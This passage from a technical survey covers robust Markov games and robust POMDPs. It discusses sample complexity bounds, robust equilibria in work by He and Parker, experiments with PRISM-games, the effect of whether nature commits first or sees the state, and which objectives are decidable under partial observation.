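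Separate worst cases can make equilibria hard to compute even if two players have directly opposed interests. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cites a proof by Jeremy McMahan and colleagues that finding a robust equilibrium in such a game is PPAD-hard if the rewards are uncertain. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria, and computer scientists expect its hardest problems to have no polynomial-time algorithm. A zero-sum game with separate worst cases can be as hard as any two-player game, because any two-player game can be converted into one. If the original payoffs are $M_1(a)$ and $M_2(a)$, constants can be subtracted until their sum is never positive. In the new game, player 2 pays player 1 an uncertain amount between $M_1(a)$ and $-M_2(a)$. Player 1's worst case is receiving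 only $M_1(a)$ and player 2's is paying $-M_2(a)$, so their worst-case payoffs match those of the original game. If nature instead favors one of the players, the game stays zero-sum.

### How many samples the players need

When the players must learn the game, they know the transition probabilities only through samples. Most recent bounds assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action. The game has $S$ states, $H$ steps, $A_i$ actions for player $i$, and rewards between 0 and 1. Player $i$ guards against every next-state distribution that can be reached from the simulator's by moving at most a share $\rho_i$ of the probability. These distributions form an L1 ball of radius $2\rho_i$.

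*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning a Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, even without nature. Most work therefore aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player its part. The mediator's rule for drawing actions is an equilibrium if no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations, and an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. In the robust version, each player compares its own worst case if it obeys the recommendations with its own worst case if it ignores them. For ordinary Markov games, about $SH^4\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to learn an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of this kind.

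In 2024 Laixin Shi and colleagues gave a bound for the robust case, but it grows with the number of joint actions. Two later results avoid this growth by changing the uncertainty set. Yuchen Jiao and Gen Li let nature replace a fixed share of every distribution with anything it chooses. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* first averages the next-state distribution over the other players' actions and lets nature distort only the average. In November 2026 Wang kept the original sets. The table leaves out logarithmic factors. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest radius (for Jiao and Li, the replaced share).

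| Source | What nature distorts | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | each joint action's distribution | $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Jiao and Li | a fixed share of each distribution | $SH^3D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* | the average over the others' actions | $SH^6D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Wang | each joint action's distribution | $SH^5D^4\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ |

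The factor $D$ appears because nature's interference works like discounting. At every step nature can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state, which scales the effect of differences between later states by $1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, the values of two states never differ by more than 5, however long the game is.

Shi and colleagues' method estimates the next-state distribution for every joint action, and ten players with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions. Algorithms for ordinary Markov games avoid this by letting each player learn only about its own actions, averaging over what the others do. Against nature, this averaging gives the wrong answer. In Wang's example, two joint actions are equally likely. One leads for certain to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and nature can move half the probability in any distribution. The worst cases for the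 two actions are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. Averaging the two distributions first leaves half the probability on the better state, and nature can move all of it to the worse one, so the worst case is 0.

Wang's algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, the players repeatedly play a one-step game whose payoffs combine the current reward with the worst-case value of what follows. In every round they draw a joint action from their current mixtures, and the simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for that joint action alone. Each player computes its worst case from the batch and adjusts the weight of the action it just played. The average of the mixtures over all rounds becomes the mediator's rule.

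Estimating the worst-case value from a batch of size $n$ gives an average error of at most $R/(2\sqrt n)$, where $R$ is the difference between the best and worst continuation values. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. The number of rounds and the batch size both grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and multiplying them gives the $\varepsilon^4$ in the denominator.

The better growth matters only when there are many players. With $H=10$, $\rho=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten actions per player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang's bound is smaller only when there are at least eight players. At eight players it is already about $6\times10^{12}$ samples per state. The result settles how the bound has to grow with the number of players, but it is far from practical. There is also a gap between Wang's bound and the known lower bound, which is proportional to $SH^3D\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$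 and assumes a less flexible way of sampling.

All four bounds grow with the number of states. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) addresses this with linear function approximation, which describes a large state space by a smaller number of features. Wang reports that when the players have no simulator and must learn while playing, the existing bounds for these uncertainty sets either grow with the number of joint actions or need further assumptions.

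### Nature on one player's side

Programs that check safety guarantees need a value that holds in every model, and zero-sum games with rectangular uncertainty have one. Castro and D'Argenio (2025) study two-player turn-based games in *Polytopal Stochastic Games*. The player whose turn it is controls the uncertainty by picking a polytope of distributions and then a distribution inside it. To give the opponent control instead, one can add an intermediate state after the move where the opponent picks the distribution.

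In their example, a robot, Roborta, crosses a sloping field while another, Rigoborto, tries to catch her. Linear inequalities limit the probabilities of sliding on each patch of ground. On level ground with an uncertainty factor of 0.2, a command succeeds with probability at most 0.8, and the probabilities of sliding left and right differ by at most a factor of 1.25. The terrain favors Rigoborto, so he picks the probabilities for both robots. Since the probability of success can be zero, he can make all of Roborta's commands fail.

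Castro and D'Argenio prove that these games are determined and that both players have pure stationary optimal strategies, for reachability and for total, discounted and average rewards. As with robust MDPs, only the polytopes' corners matter, so the game reduces to an ordinary turn-based game. They also show that the decision problems are in NP and coNP. Since November 2026, the polynomial-time methods for turn-based games have improved on this bound for reachability, discounted rewards and average rewards.

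He and Parker, in January 2026, let the players move at the same moment. Each joint action has an interval for every transition probability. Their robust value exists if it doesn't matter which player commits first, with nature always choosing last:

$$\sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2}\inf_{P}u_1(\sigma,P)=\inf_{\sigma_2}\sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{P}u_1(\sigma,P).$$

To show that the value exists, they merge nature with player 2. They add a state $(s,a)$, as in the translation of robust MDPs into games, but here for every joint action $a$. Player 1 does nothing in this state, and player 2 picks the corner. The result is an ordinary game with finitely many states and actions, so it has a value by Martin's theorem.

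They also prove that nature may commit before the players without changing this value:

$$\sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2}\inf_{P}u_1(\sigma,P)=\inf_{P}\sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma,P).$$

For reachability, the right-hand side is at least the value $v$ of the merged game, because committing first can't help nature. In the merged game the minimiser has an optimal stationary strategy, which consists of a strategy for the original player 2 and, for each joint action, a mixture of corners. Each mixture is a single distribution inside the set, so together the mixtures form one model $P^*$. If nature announces $P^*$ in advance, player 2's part of the strategy still holds player 1 to $v$, so the right-hand side is also at most $v$.

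The order of moves mattered in the two-roads example because one choice by nature affected both of the planner's actions, whereas here nature chooses separately for each joint action. He and Parker also state that both players have optimal stationary strategies. That claim is too strong for a maximiser with a reachability objective, because hide-or-run is one of these games and its runner has no optimal strategy. The theorem on the order of moves does not depend on the claim.

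The value satisfies a Bellman equation that combines Shapley's with the robust one:

$$V(s)=\max_{x}\min_{y}\sum_{a_1,a_2}x(a_1)\,y(a_2)\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the players' mixtures and $a=(a_1,a_2)$. Nature's minimum does not depend on $x$ or $y$, so a program can first find nature's reply to each joint action with the greedy rule for intervals, then write the results into a matrix and solve the matrix game by linear programming. It does not have to construct the merged game.

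In the snowball game where hiding is risky, the value is about 0.586 if a runner who hides while the thrower waits survives with probability 1/2. Suppose instead that nature chooses this probability from between 0.4 and 0.6. An adversarial nature picks 0.4, and the equation becomes $v=1-v+0.4v^2$, so $v$ is about 0.564. The runner now runs with probability 0.436 instead of 0.414, because hiding has become more dangerous. If nature were on the runner's side, it would pick 0.6 and the value would be about 0.613.

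### Equilibria that survive every model

For players with different objectives, He and Parker use the strictest definition. They call a combination of strategies a robust Nash equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every model, starting from every state. For unlimited play, they allow a player to gain up to $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. Among these equilibria, they look for the one with the highest worst-case total payoff.

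In their simplest example without a robust equilibrium, player 2 makes the only real decision, between an action that reaches her target with probability $p$ and one that reaches it with probability $q$. When $p$ and $q$ are fixed, there is an equilibrium in which she takes the better action. But if $q$ is 0.5 and $p$ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, no strategy is optimal for every $p$, because she should never take the first action when $p=0.4$ and never take the second when $p=0.6$.

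The example also shows how much stricter this requirement is than a guarantee. A player who wants the best worst case takes the second action, which secures 0.5. He and Parker state that in zero-sum games robust equilibria correspond exactly to equilibria of the merged game. One direction holds, but the example is a counterexample to the other if we add an opponent who has no choices and receives the negative of the player's payoff.

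To find robust equilibria, they turn nature into a third player whose payoff is $-(u_1+u_2)$. The construction again adds a state $(s,a)$ for every joint action, but the third player picks the corner there. Every robust equilibrium is an equilibrium of this three-player game, because it must be an equilibrium under every model, including nature's choice $P^*$. The converse fails, as (B, B) in the table above shows, so equilibria of the three-player game are only candidates for robust equilibria.

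A second test filters the candidates. To test $\sigma$, He and Parker fix one player's strategy and give the other player, $i$, an interval MDP, the deviation model. Player $i$ chooses how to deviate from $\sigma$, and nature now helps, so the optimistic value is meant to equal the largest possible gain,

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sup_{\sigma_i'}\ \big[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i},P)-u_i(\sigma,P)\big].$$

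Only pure deviations need to be considered, because in a fixed model against a fixed opponent the player faces an ordinary MDP. If either player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, the program discards the candidate. In the one-step game, player 2 can gain $p-0.3$, at most 0.1, by leaving (B, B), and player 1 can gain $2q-1$, at most 0.2, by leaving (A, A). With $\varepsilon=0$ both candidates fail, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ only (B, B) passes.

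I think the deviation model has a flaw in games with more than one step. Its reward in each state is what the deviation earns there minus what $\sigma$ would earn in the same state, so a deviation that earns nothing at once but makes a better state more likely shows no gain. In the example with $p$ and $q$, suppose player 2 receives her reward only after arriving at the target. Switching to the first action gains 0.1 if $p=0.6$, but the deviation model gives 0. A candidate that passes the test is still an equilibrium against a nature that minimises the total. To ensure that it is an equilibrium under every model, the test would have to compare total future payoffs, using the same $P$ for the deviation and for $\sigma$.

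Even without nature, no algorithm can decide for every stochastic game whether it has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges. Brice recalls this result in the thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025), and it holds even if rewards come only at final vertices. The work of He and Parker covers a narrower class of games, with two players (or two coalitions) and stationary strategies for unlimited play. They assume that each side reaches its target with probability 1 whatever anyone does.

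### Experiments with PRISM-games

He and Parker built their methods into PRISM-games. They took standard benchmarks with known probabilities and replaced each probability other than 0 and 1 with an interval, usually extending 0.01 on either side. They obtained the zero-sum results below on a machine with a laptop-class processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Zero-sum benchmark | States | Seconds, known probabilities | Seconds, intervals | Value, known probabilities | Value, intervals |
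|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaching a goal, 12 by 12 grid, 12 steps | 20,450 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Radio jamming, 12 time slots | 1,623 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Futures market, 36 months | 1,398,441 | 855 | 1,012 | 4.85 | 4.70 |

Adding nature at most roughly doubles the running time, as expected if the only extra work is a sort for each joint action. It can also reduce the time. The largest model, in which users of the Aloha protocol share a radio channel, has 2,237,981 states and took 4,261 seconds with intervals and 4,670 without, because the values settled in fewer rounds with intervals. Small errors in the probabilities add up along a path, so they can change the value considerably. An error of 0.01 in each probability lowers the robot's guaranteed chance of success from 0.52 to 0.42.

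Some of the reported values need careful interpretation. In the Aloha model, the players named in the query minimise an expected cost, and adding the intervals lowers the value from 4.65 to 4.54. The intervals contain the original probabilities, so the worst case for these players can't be lower than the original value. Nature must therefore have worked against the other side, and 4.54 is not a cost that the minimising players can guarantee. The program also keeps PRISM's usual stopping rule, which doesn't bound the error.

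With different objectives the cost of robustness is much greater. The values here are the players' total payoffs.

| Benchmark with two objectives | States | Seconds, known probabilities | Seconds, intervals | Total, known probabilities | Total, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 12 by 12 grid, 12 steps | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,896 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Aloha with a deadline | 413,035 | 4.0 | 3,306 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
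| Medium access control | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 | 34.35 | 34.06 |

In every round and every state, the program lists the equilibria of a matrix game, which can take exponential time, and tests each one in the deviation model. The running time depends more on the number of actions than on the number of states. In the Aloha model, the players have a real choice in very few states, so a game with over 400,000 states was feasible.

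In the two-robot benchmark, the program was often fastest when the intervals were either very narrow or nearly as wide as the model allowed. Wide intervals give nature more options, but they also reduce the differences between states, so the values converge sooner.

The program found no robust equilibrium for one benchmark, in which two robots each tried to minimise the expected cost of reaching a goal. Even with intervals of only 0.01 on either side, no candidate passed the test.

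## When the planner or nature cannot see the state

In the games so far, both sides know the current state, though they may not see each other's current move. Many planners don't know the state. A doctor sees symptoms but not the disease, and a robot's sensors may give it the wrong position. When states are hidden, some planning problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, even if nobody opposes the planner. Against nature, the value also depends on details that often make no difference under full observation, such as whether nature may change its choice over time.

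### Beliefs, and why they fail against an opponent

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP with an observation function $O$. In state $s$ the planner sees only $O(s)$, and several states can look the same. (A random signal fits this format if the state records it.) A planner who knows the transition probabilities can keep a belief $b$, which is a probability distribution over the states. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

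$$b'(s')=\frac1N\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')\qquad\text{for every state } s' \text{ with } O(s')=z,$$

and 0 for all other states, where $N$ makes the numbers add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the planner's history that matters for the future. The planner can therefore treat it as the state of an ordinary MDP, although one with infinitely many states.

In a partially observable stochastic game, each player has its own observation function. It is enough to consider games in which the players take turns, because simultaneous moves can be modelled by having one player move first and the other reply without seeing that move.

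A planner that cannot see the state can't update its belief about it correctly without knowing nature's strategy. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A faulty machine turns on a warning light half the time, and a sound one does so with a probability $p$ that nature picks between 0.1 and 0.9. If the light comes on, the machine is faulty with probability $0.5/(0.5+p)$, which is 0.83 for $p=0.1$ and 0.36 for $p=0.9$. The planner doesn't know $p$, and nature's best choice of $p$ depends on how the planner will interpret the light.

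In 2021 Hideaki Nakao, Ruiwei Jiang and Siqian Shen assumed that the planner sees nature's past choices, so it can update its belief correctly. Without that assumption, the analysis has to track more than the planner's belief. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), Bovy, Suilen and colleagues track nature's strategy together with the joint history of both sides. Neither side sees this joint history during play, but it is enough to prove that every finite-horizon robust POMDP (a robust MDP with partial observations) has a value.

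### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in a 2003 paper that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether a planner with no time limit can reach a target with probability above a given threshold. This holds even for a blind planner, who makes the same observation in every state and so can only follow a sequence of actions chosen in advance.

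The proof turns a computer program into a POMDP. The planner has to write out, one action at a time, a run of the program from start to halt. The POMDP's transitions check the run, and play moves to the target if the run passes. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can decide whether the planner can succeed.

A POMDP has finitely many states, so it can't store the large numbers in the run and compare them directly, but it can compare them by flipping coins. Suppose the planner writes a number as $n$ marks and later copies it as $m$ marks. The POMDP picks one of three tests at random.

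| Probability of the test | Coins tossed | Result if all land heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | two for each of the $n$ marks | "error" |
| 1/4 | two for each of the $m$ marks | "error" |
| 1/2 | one for each of the $n+m$ marks | "match" |

Usually at least one coin lands tails and there is no result. "Error" has probability $\frac14(4^{-n}+4^{-m})$ and "match" has probability $\frac12 2^{-(n+m)}$, so the ratio of the two is

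$$\tfrac12\big(2^{\,n-m}+2^{\,m-n}\big).$$

This is 1 if $n=m$ and at least 5/4 otherwise. Tossing ten times as many coins leaves the 1 unchanged and raises the lower bound of 5/4 to about 512. The planner now repeats the run until it has ten results, and fails if all ten are "error". A correct copy fails with probability 1/1,024, and a wrong one passes with probability at most about 2%. The wait for ten results is enormous for large numbers, but this doesn't matter without a time limit.

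Condon and Richard Lipton used such tests in 1989 to check whole runs. Latha and colleagues apply the result to a blind planner. For any fixed probabilities $a<b$ between 0 and 1, one can build a POMDP that depends on whether the program halts. If it does, the planner can reach the target with probability above $b$. If it does not, the planner can reach it with probability at most $a$. An algorithm that approximated the best probability could tell the two cases apart and so decide whether the program halts. No algorithm can do this for every program, so approximation is impossible too.

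It is easier to decide whether a player can win almost surely (with probability 1). In 2009 Nathalie Bertrand, Blaise Genest and Hugo Gimbert gave an algorithm that decides this for finite reachability games in which both players receive only signals about the state. The winner needs only finite memory, though possibly a doubly exponential amount.

Their theorem allows players to remember their own random choices, which can raise the planner's chance of winning. Suppose that in every round nature secretly guesses a side, left or right, and the planner then names a side twice. If the planner's two answers differ, it loses. If they agree, the planner wins if nature guessed wrong, and they play another round if nature guessed right. If the planner tosses a coin and gives the result as both answers, it never loses and wins each round with probability 1/2, so it wins the game almost surely. If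 its answers may depend on its observations but not on its earlier answers, it can no longer ensure that two random answers agree. By tossing a fair coin for each answer, it wins a round with probability 1/4 and loses it with probability 1/2, so it wins the game with probability 1/3, which is the best possible under this restriction.

Hidden states can also stop the scaled discounted values from converging as $\gamma$ tends to 1, although Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem guarantees convergence under full observation. Bruno Ziliotto found a game where this happens with only seven states and two actions per player. The players take turns, and both see every action, every payoff and the same public signals.

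As in the variant presented by Renault, the cause is gaps in the risks that a player can choose when leaving an unfavourable position. In that variant the gaps came from an infinite action set, but here they come from the beliefs, so two actions are enough. Each consecutive favourable signal reduces the risk of leaving by a fixed factor, such as 4, and an unfavourable signal cancels the progress.

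### When nature commits and what it sees

Takayuki Osogami introduced robust POMDPs in 2015. In his model, nature is dynamic, meaning it may choose new probabilities at every step, and it sees the planner's action before choosing. Other researchers, including Suilen and colleagues in 2020, assumed a static nature, which keeps the same probabilities throughout and commits to them before the planner acts. Bovy and colleagues compared six published methods and found that each used one of these two combinations of assumptions. In one case, the problem was stated as having a fixed unknown model, but the algorithm solved the game against a dynamic nature.

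The order of moves can matter even when both sides can see the state, as on the two roads. In Bovy and colleagues' version, nature chooses $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Action $a$ gives a reward of 300 with probability $p$, and action $b$ gives the same reward with probability $1-p$. The planner gets 30 if nature sees the action before choosing $p$, and 150 if nature chooses $p$ first and the planner can't see it. He and Parker's theorem on the order of moves does not apply, because the same $p$ affects both actions.

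Bovy and colleagues use the word "stickiness" for how long nature's choices stay fixed. In their example of a delivery drone, nature should be static if a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, and dynamic if the drift comes from changing wind. In an intermediate case, a town tries out different positions for its drone detectors and then leaves them in place, so nature may vary the probability of detection at first but must eventually settle on one.

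Under full observation, static and dynamic nature do equal harm in discounted games with (s,a)-rectangular sets. Bovy and colleagues show with a small game that this fails when states are hidden. Their game can be described with two coins, X and Y, which land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Nature chooses each probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The planner and nature both see a signal, which is blue or red with equal probability. After blue, the coin in play is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After red, it is always Y. The planner then bets without seeing the coin or how it landed.

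| Bet | If the coin is X | If the coin is Y |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 200 for heads | 100 for tails |
| $b$ | 100 for tails | 200 for heads |

If nature is static and sets $p=q=1/3$, every bet is worth $66\tfrac23$ on average, so the planner can't get more. The planner can guarantee this amount by choosing $a$ with probability 1/3 after blue and 0.7 after red. With these probabilities, a lower $q$ lowers the planner's average payoff after blue by exactly as much as it raises it after red, and $p$ has no effect.

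A dynamic nature that sees the signal can choose a different $q$ after each signal. After red it keeps $q=1/3$. After blue it lowers $q$ to 0.1 and sets $p$ to about 0.307, which makes both bets worth about 64.3. The value of the game falls to $65\tfrac12$. Nature gains because two different histories lead to coin Y, and the planner, who remembers the signal, bets differently after each. The gain does not come from changing a choice during a single play, since play never returns to a state.

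If nature could not see the signal, it would have to pick one $p$ and one $q$ for both cases, and the value would return to $66\tfrac23$. The value can therefore depend as much on what nature sees as on whether it has to stay consistent.

In a longer version of the game, the value is about 74.0 against a static nature, 70.8 against a dynamic one, and 71.9 under an intermediate rule. Under that rule, nature must keep a probability fixed once that probability may, as far as nature can tell, have influenced a move.

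Bovy and colleagues prove that finite-horizon games have a value under all these assumptions. They leave open whether discounted games without a horizon have one, but cutting the game off shows that they do. If no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the rewards from step $n$ on change any discounted payoff by at most $\gamma^nR/(1-\gamma)$. The lower and upper values are equal in the game cut off at step $n$, so in the full game they differ by at most twice this amount. This bound holds for every $n$ and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the two values are equal. This argument does not show that both sides have strategies that attain the value.

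### A hidden model

In the longer coin game, a static nature has to randomise before play begins. It sets $p=q=0.1$ with probability 0.71, $p=q=0.9$ with probability 0.26, and $p=0.9$, $q=0.1$ with probability 0.03. A planner who knew these odds would face an ordinary POMDP in which the hidden state also includes which of the three models nature drew.

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, study the case where the planner sees the state but does not know which of finitely many models, which they call environments, is the true one. The models might represent several experts' opinions of how a system behaves, or the possible positions of an obstacle, as *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) suggests. The planner wants one strategy that does well in every environment.

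One can also ask for a strategy that does well on average, given prior probabilities for the environments. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) studies both versions. A minimax argument connects them. Let $f(\sigma,e)$ be the payoff of strategy $\sigma$ in environment $e$, and let $\mu$ range over the possible priors. If the planner may randomise, then

$$\sup_\sigma\,\min_e f(\sigma,e)=\min_\mu\,\sup_\sigma\,\sum_e\mu(e)f(\sigma,e).$$

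For a fixed $\mu$, the maximisation on the right is a POMDP whose state also includes the hidden environment, which is drawn at random at the start and never changes. The worst-case value is the value of this POMDP under the least favourable prior.

In the repeated two-roads game from Grand-Clément's notes, one road is permanently open, the other is permanently closed, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the left road is open with probability 0.8, the planner tries it first and averages 4.56. Nature does best with an even prior, which lowers the average to 4.29. Against that prior, the planner can start with the left road, since both roads are equally likely to be open. But this pure strategy guarantees only 3.84, because the left road may be closed. To guarantee 4.29, the planner has to choose the first road by a coin toss.

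A problem with several environments is a POMDP once the prior over environments is fixed. Finding the worst prior is a separate step, and the planner needs randomisation to guard against every prior at once. Two papers that disagree about the models are therefore both right. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, turn the problem into a POMDP by hiding the environment. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) objects that a POMDP cannot express an adversarial choice of environment, and points out that pure strategies are enough in POMDPs but not in multiple-environment MDPs.

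A hidden environment is easier to handle than a hidden state because the environment never changes. Once the planner has ruled out an environment, it stays ruled out, so with $n$ environments the list of candidates can shrink at most $n-1$ times. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* uses this to decide in polynomial space whether a single strategy can reach the target almost surely in every environment, and proves the problem PSPACE-complete.

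A planner can identify some environments with certainty, but others only with increasing confidence. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* illustrates both cases with a deck of three cards. In the first example, one card is missing, and the planner has to name it after watching random draws with replacement. The planner is certain once both remaining cards have appeared, which happens within ten draws with probability $1-2^{-9}$, about 99.8%, and eventually with probability 1. In the second example, one card has a duplicate, and the planner has to name that card. It can become as confident as it likes by counting draws, but no finite record rules out the other possibilities, so it can win limit-surely but not almost surely. The same paper shows that deciding whether the value is 1 is PSPACE-complete, and that an algorithm can approximate the value. Neither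 problem has an algorithm for general POMDPs.

Raskin and Sankur found that winning strategies may need infinite memory as well as randomisation. With finite memory, the planner can still come as close as it likes to any probability it can achieve. If the memory size is fixed in advance, finding a strategy reduces to solving a system of quadratic equations, which is possible in polynomial space.

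### From robust POMDPs to games and back

Latha and colleagues prove that the equivalence between robust MDPs and turn-based games also holds with hidden states, for (s,a)-rectangular polytopic sets and a dynamic nature. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, they again add a state $(s,a)$ in which nature picks a corner of the polytope. Each side observes the same thing there as in $s$, so every observation occurs twice in a row and neither side learns anything from the extra step.

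Translating a game into a robust POMDP is harder because the minimiser in a game receives an observation between the maximiser's move and its own, whereas nature in a robust POMDP chooses the distribution immediately after the planner acts, without a new observation. Adding states with a dummy action solves this, as in the fully observed case. In these states, nature sees what the minimiser would have seen and then chooses. The rewards depend on labels that record the minimiser's last move, and neither side can see these labels.

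In an ordinary game, a player who can't tell two states apart must behave the same way in both. In Latha and colleagues' robust POMDPs, nature can prepare a suitable reply for each state even when it can't see which one is the true state. It names a distribution for every state that matches its observation, and chance uses the one for the true state. But nature still lacks information about the history, such as the colour of the signal in the coin game.

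*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* removes this difference by splitting nature's move into a series of choices. Nature chooses what to do in each of the states that look the same to it, and the game uses only the choice for the true state. All series have the same length, because otherwise the planner could learn something from the delay.

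This translation does not work for a static nature, because the game would have to keep track of nature's choice. Bovy and colleagues record that choice in the state, so a continuous uncertainty set produces infinitely many states. With a finite list of models, the game stays finite.

### What is decidable for rewards

Latha and colleagues used the equivalence to work out which reward problems an algorithm can solve. In each problem, the question is whether the planner can guarantee more than a threshold $c$. The answers below hold for robust POMDPs and the corresponding games, and cover the expected payoff and the three risk measures mentioned with the fully observed translation.

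| Objective | Can an algorithm decide whether the value exceeds $c$? | Can it approximate the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed horizon | yes | yes |
| Total reward without a horizon | no | no |
| Long-run average | no | no |
| Discounted | no for expected value and conditional value-at-risk; open for mean-variance and entropic risk | yes |

The two negative rows follow from the gap for the blind planner. If the planner receives a reward once on reaching the target, or at every step spent there, an algorithm that could estimate the reward could also decide whether a program halts. These are POMDPs with known probabilities, so the limits hold even without an adversarial nature.

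With a fixed horizon, each side has finitely many histories, so a finite list of probabilities describes a strategy. The planner can guarantee a given expected reward exactly when some choice of its probabilities satisfies a polynomial inequality for every permitted choice of nature's. Alfred Tarski's algorithm for statements about real numbers can decide this. The problem is PSPACE-hard even without nature, and Latha and colleagues leave its exact complexity in robust POMDPs open.

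When rewards are discounted, one can approximate the payoff by ignoring everything after a certain step. At $\gamma=0.9$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the first 66 steps determine the payoff to within 0.01. This proves that approximation is possible, but the method is impractical because two possible observations per step give $2^{66}$, or about $7\times10^{19}$, observation histories of that length.

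An algorithm can approximate the discounted value but can't decide whether it exceeds $c$. Ever better approximations eventually show which side of $c$ the value lies on, unless the two are equal, in which case they never settle the question. Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, shows how this is connected to the halting problem. Suppose the planner receives 1 on reaching the target and nothing otherwise. The conditional value-at-risk is then positive exactly when the planner reaches the target with probability above $1-\alpha$. But if reaching it takes 1,000 steps, discounting at $\gamma=0.9$ shrinks the reward to about $10^{-46}$, and no algorithm can determine in advance how small a positive value it has to detect.

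It is still open whether an algorithm can decide if the discounted value is at least $c$, rather than strictly above it.

### Logical objectives

*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (August 2026) covers objectives that depend on which states a play visits and how often. Its results below are for a planner who can't see the state. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

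| The planner wants to | Surely | Almost surely | Limit-surely | With probability at least $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open | undecidable | undecidable |
| avoid a bad state for ever | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| visit a target infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open | undecidable | undecidable |
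| visit a bad state only finitely often | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Sure winning is decidable because exact probabilities don't matter. Instead of a belief, a program can track the set of states the game might be in. There are finitely many such sets, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of states, since twenty states already have about a million sets.

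Avoiding a bad state is the only one of these goals for which limit-sure winning is decidable. Every failure happens at some definite step, so if strategies exist that avoid the bad state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some sequence of them converges to a strategy that avoids it with probability 1. Limit-sure and almost-sure winning are therefore the same for this goal. The argument fails for reaching a target. In hide-or-run, for example, the runner's near-optimal strategies converge to hiding for ever.

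Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert's older algorithm also handles two players with partial information, but it does not settle the open entries, which concern strategies that depend only on observations. A planner who can't use its own earlier random choices may be unable to win almost surely even when a planner with a better memory could, as in the game of naming a side twice.

### Solvers with finite memory

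Practical solvers limit the planner to a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state and observation determine the probabilities of the actions and the next memory state. Once the controller is fixed, only nature has choices left. If nature may choose separately for each pair of a state and a memory state, solving the robust Bellman equation gives the controller's worst-case discounted value.

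The result is also a valid guarantee against a static nature, but it may be pessimistic. In the coin game, the strategy that guarantees $66\tfrac23$ against a static nature has to remember the signal. An evaluation that lets nature pick a new $q$ for each memory state gives this strategy only $62\tfrac23$, because nature can choose 0.1 after blue and 0.9 after red.

Finding a good controller is harder than evaluating one. The probabilities of successive choices multiply, so a search can stop at a strategy that is far from the best even though no small change improves it. Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) replaced the problem with a series of linear programmes and tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance and spacecraft motion planning.

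Two 2025 papers by Maris Galesloot and colleagues present methods that alternate between finding a model on which the current controller performs badly and improving the controller against that model. The first method trains a recurrent neural network and extracts a finite controller from it. In experiments, it did better than an existing robust solver. The second takes a finite list of POMDPs and improves the controller by gradient ascent on its worst-case payoff. A verification program finds the worst POMDP without testing each one separately, so the method could handle lists of more than 100,000.

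These solvers can certify what a controller guarantees, but not how much better another strategy might do. For reachability and long-run averages, no algorithm can estimate the value to a chosen accuracy in every case. The same is true of the controller's shortfall, since adding it to the guarantee would give the value.
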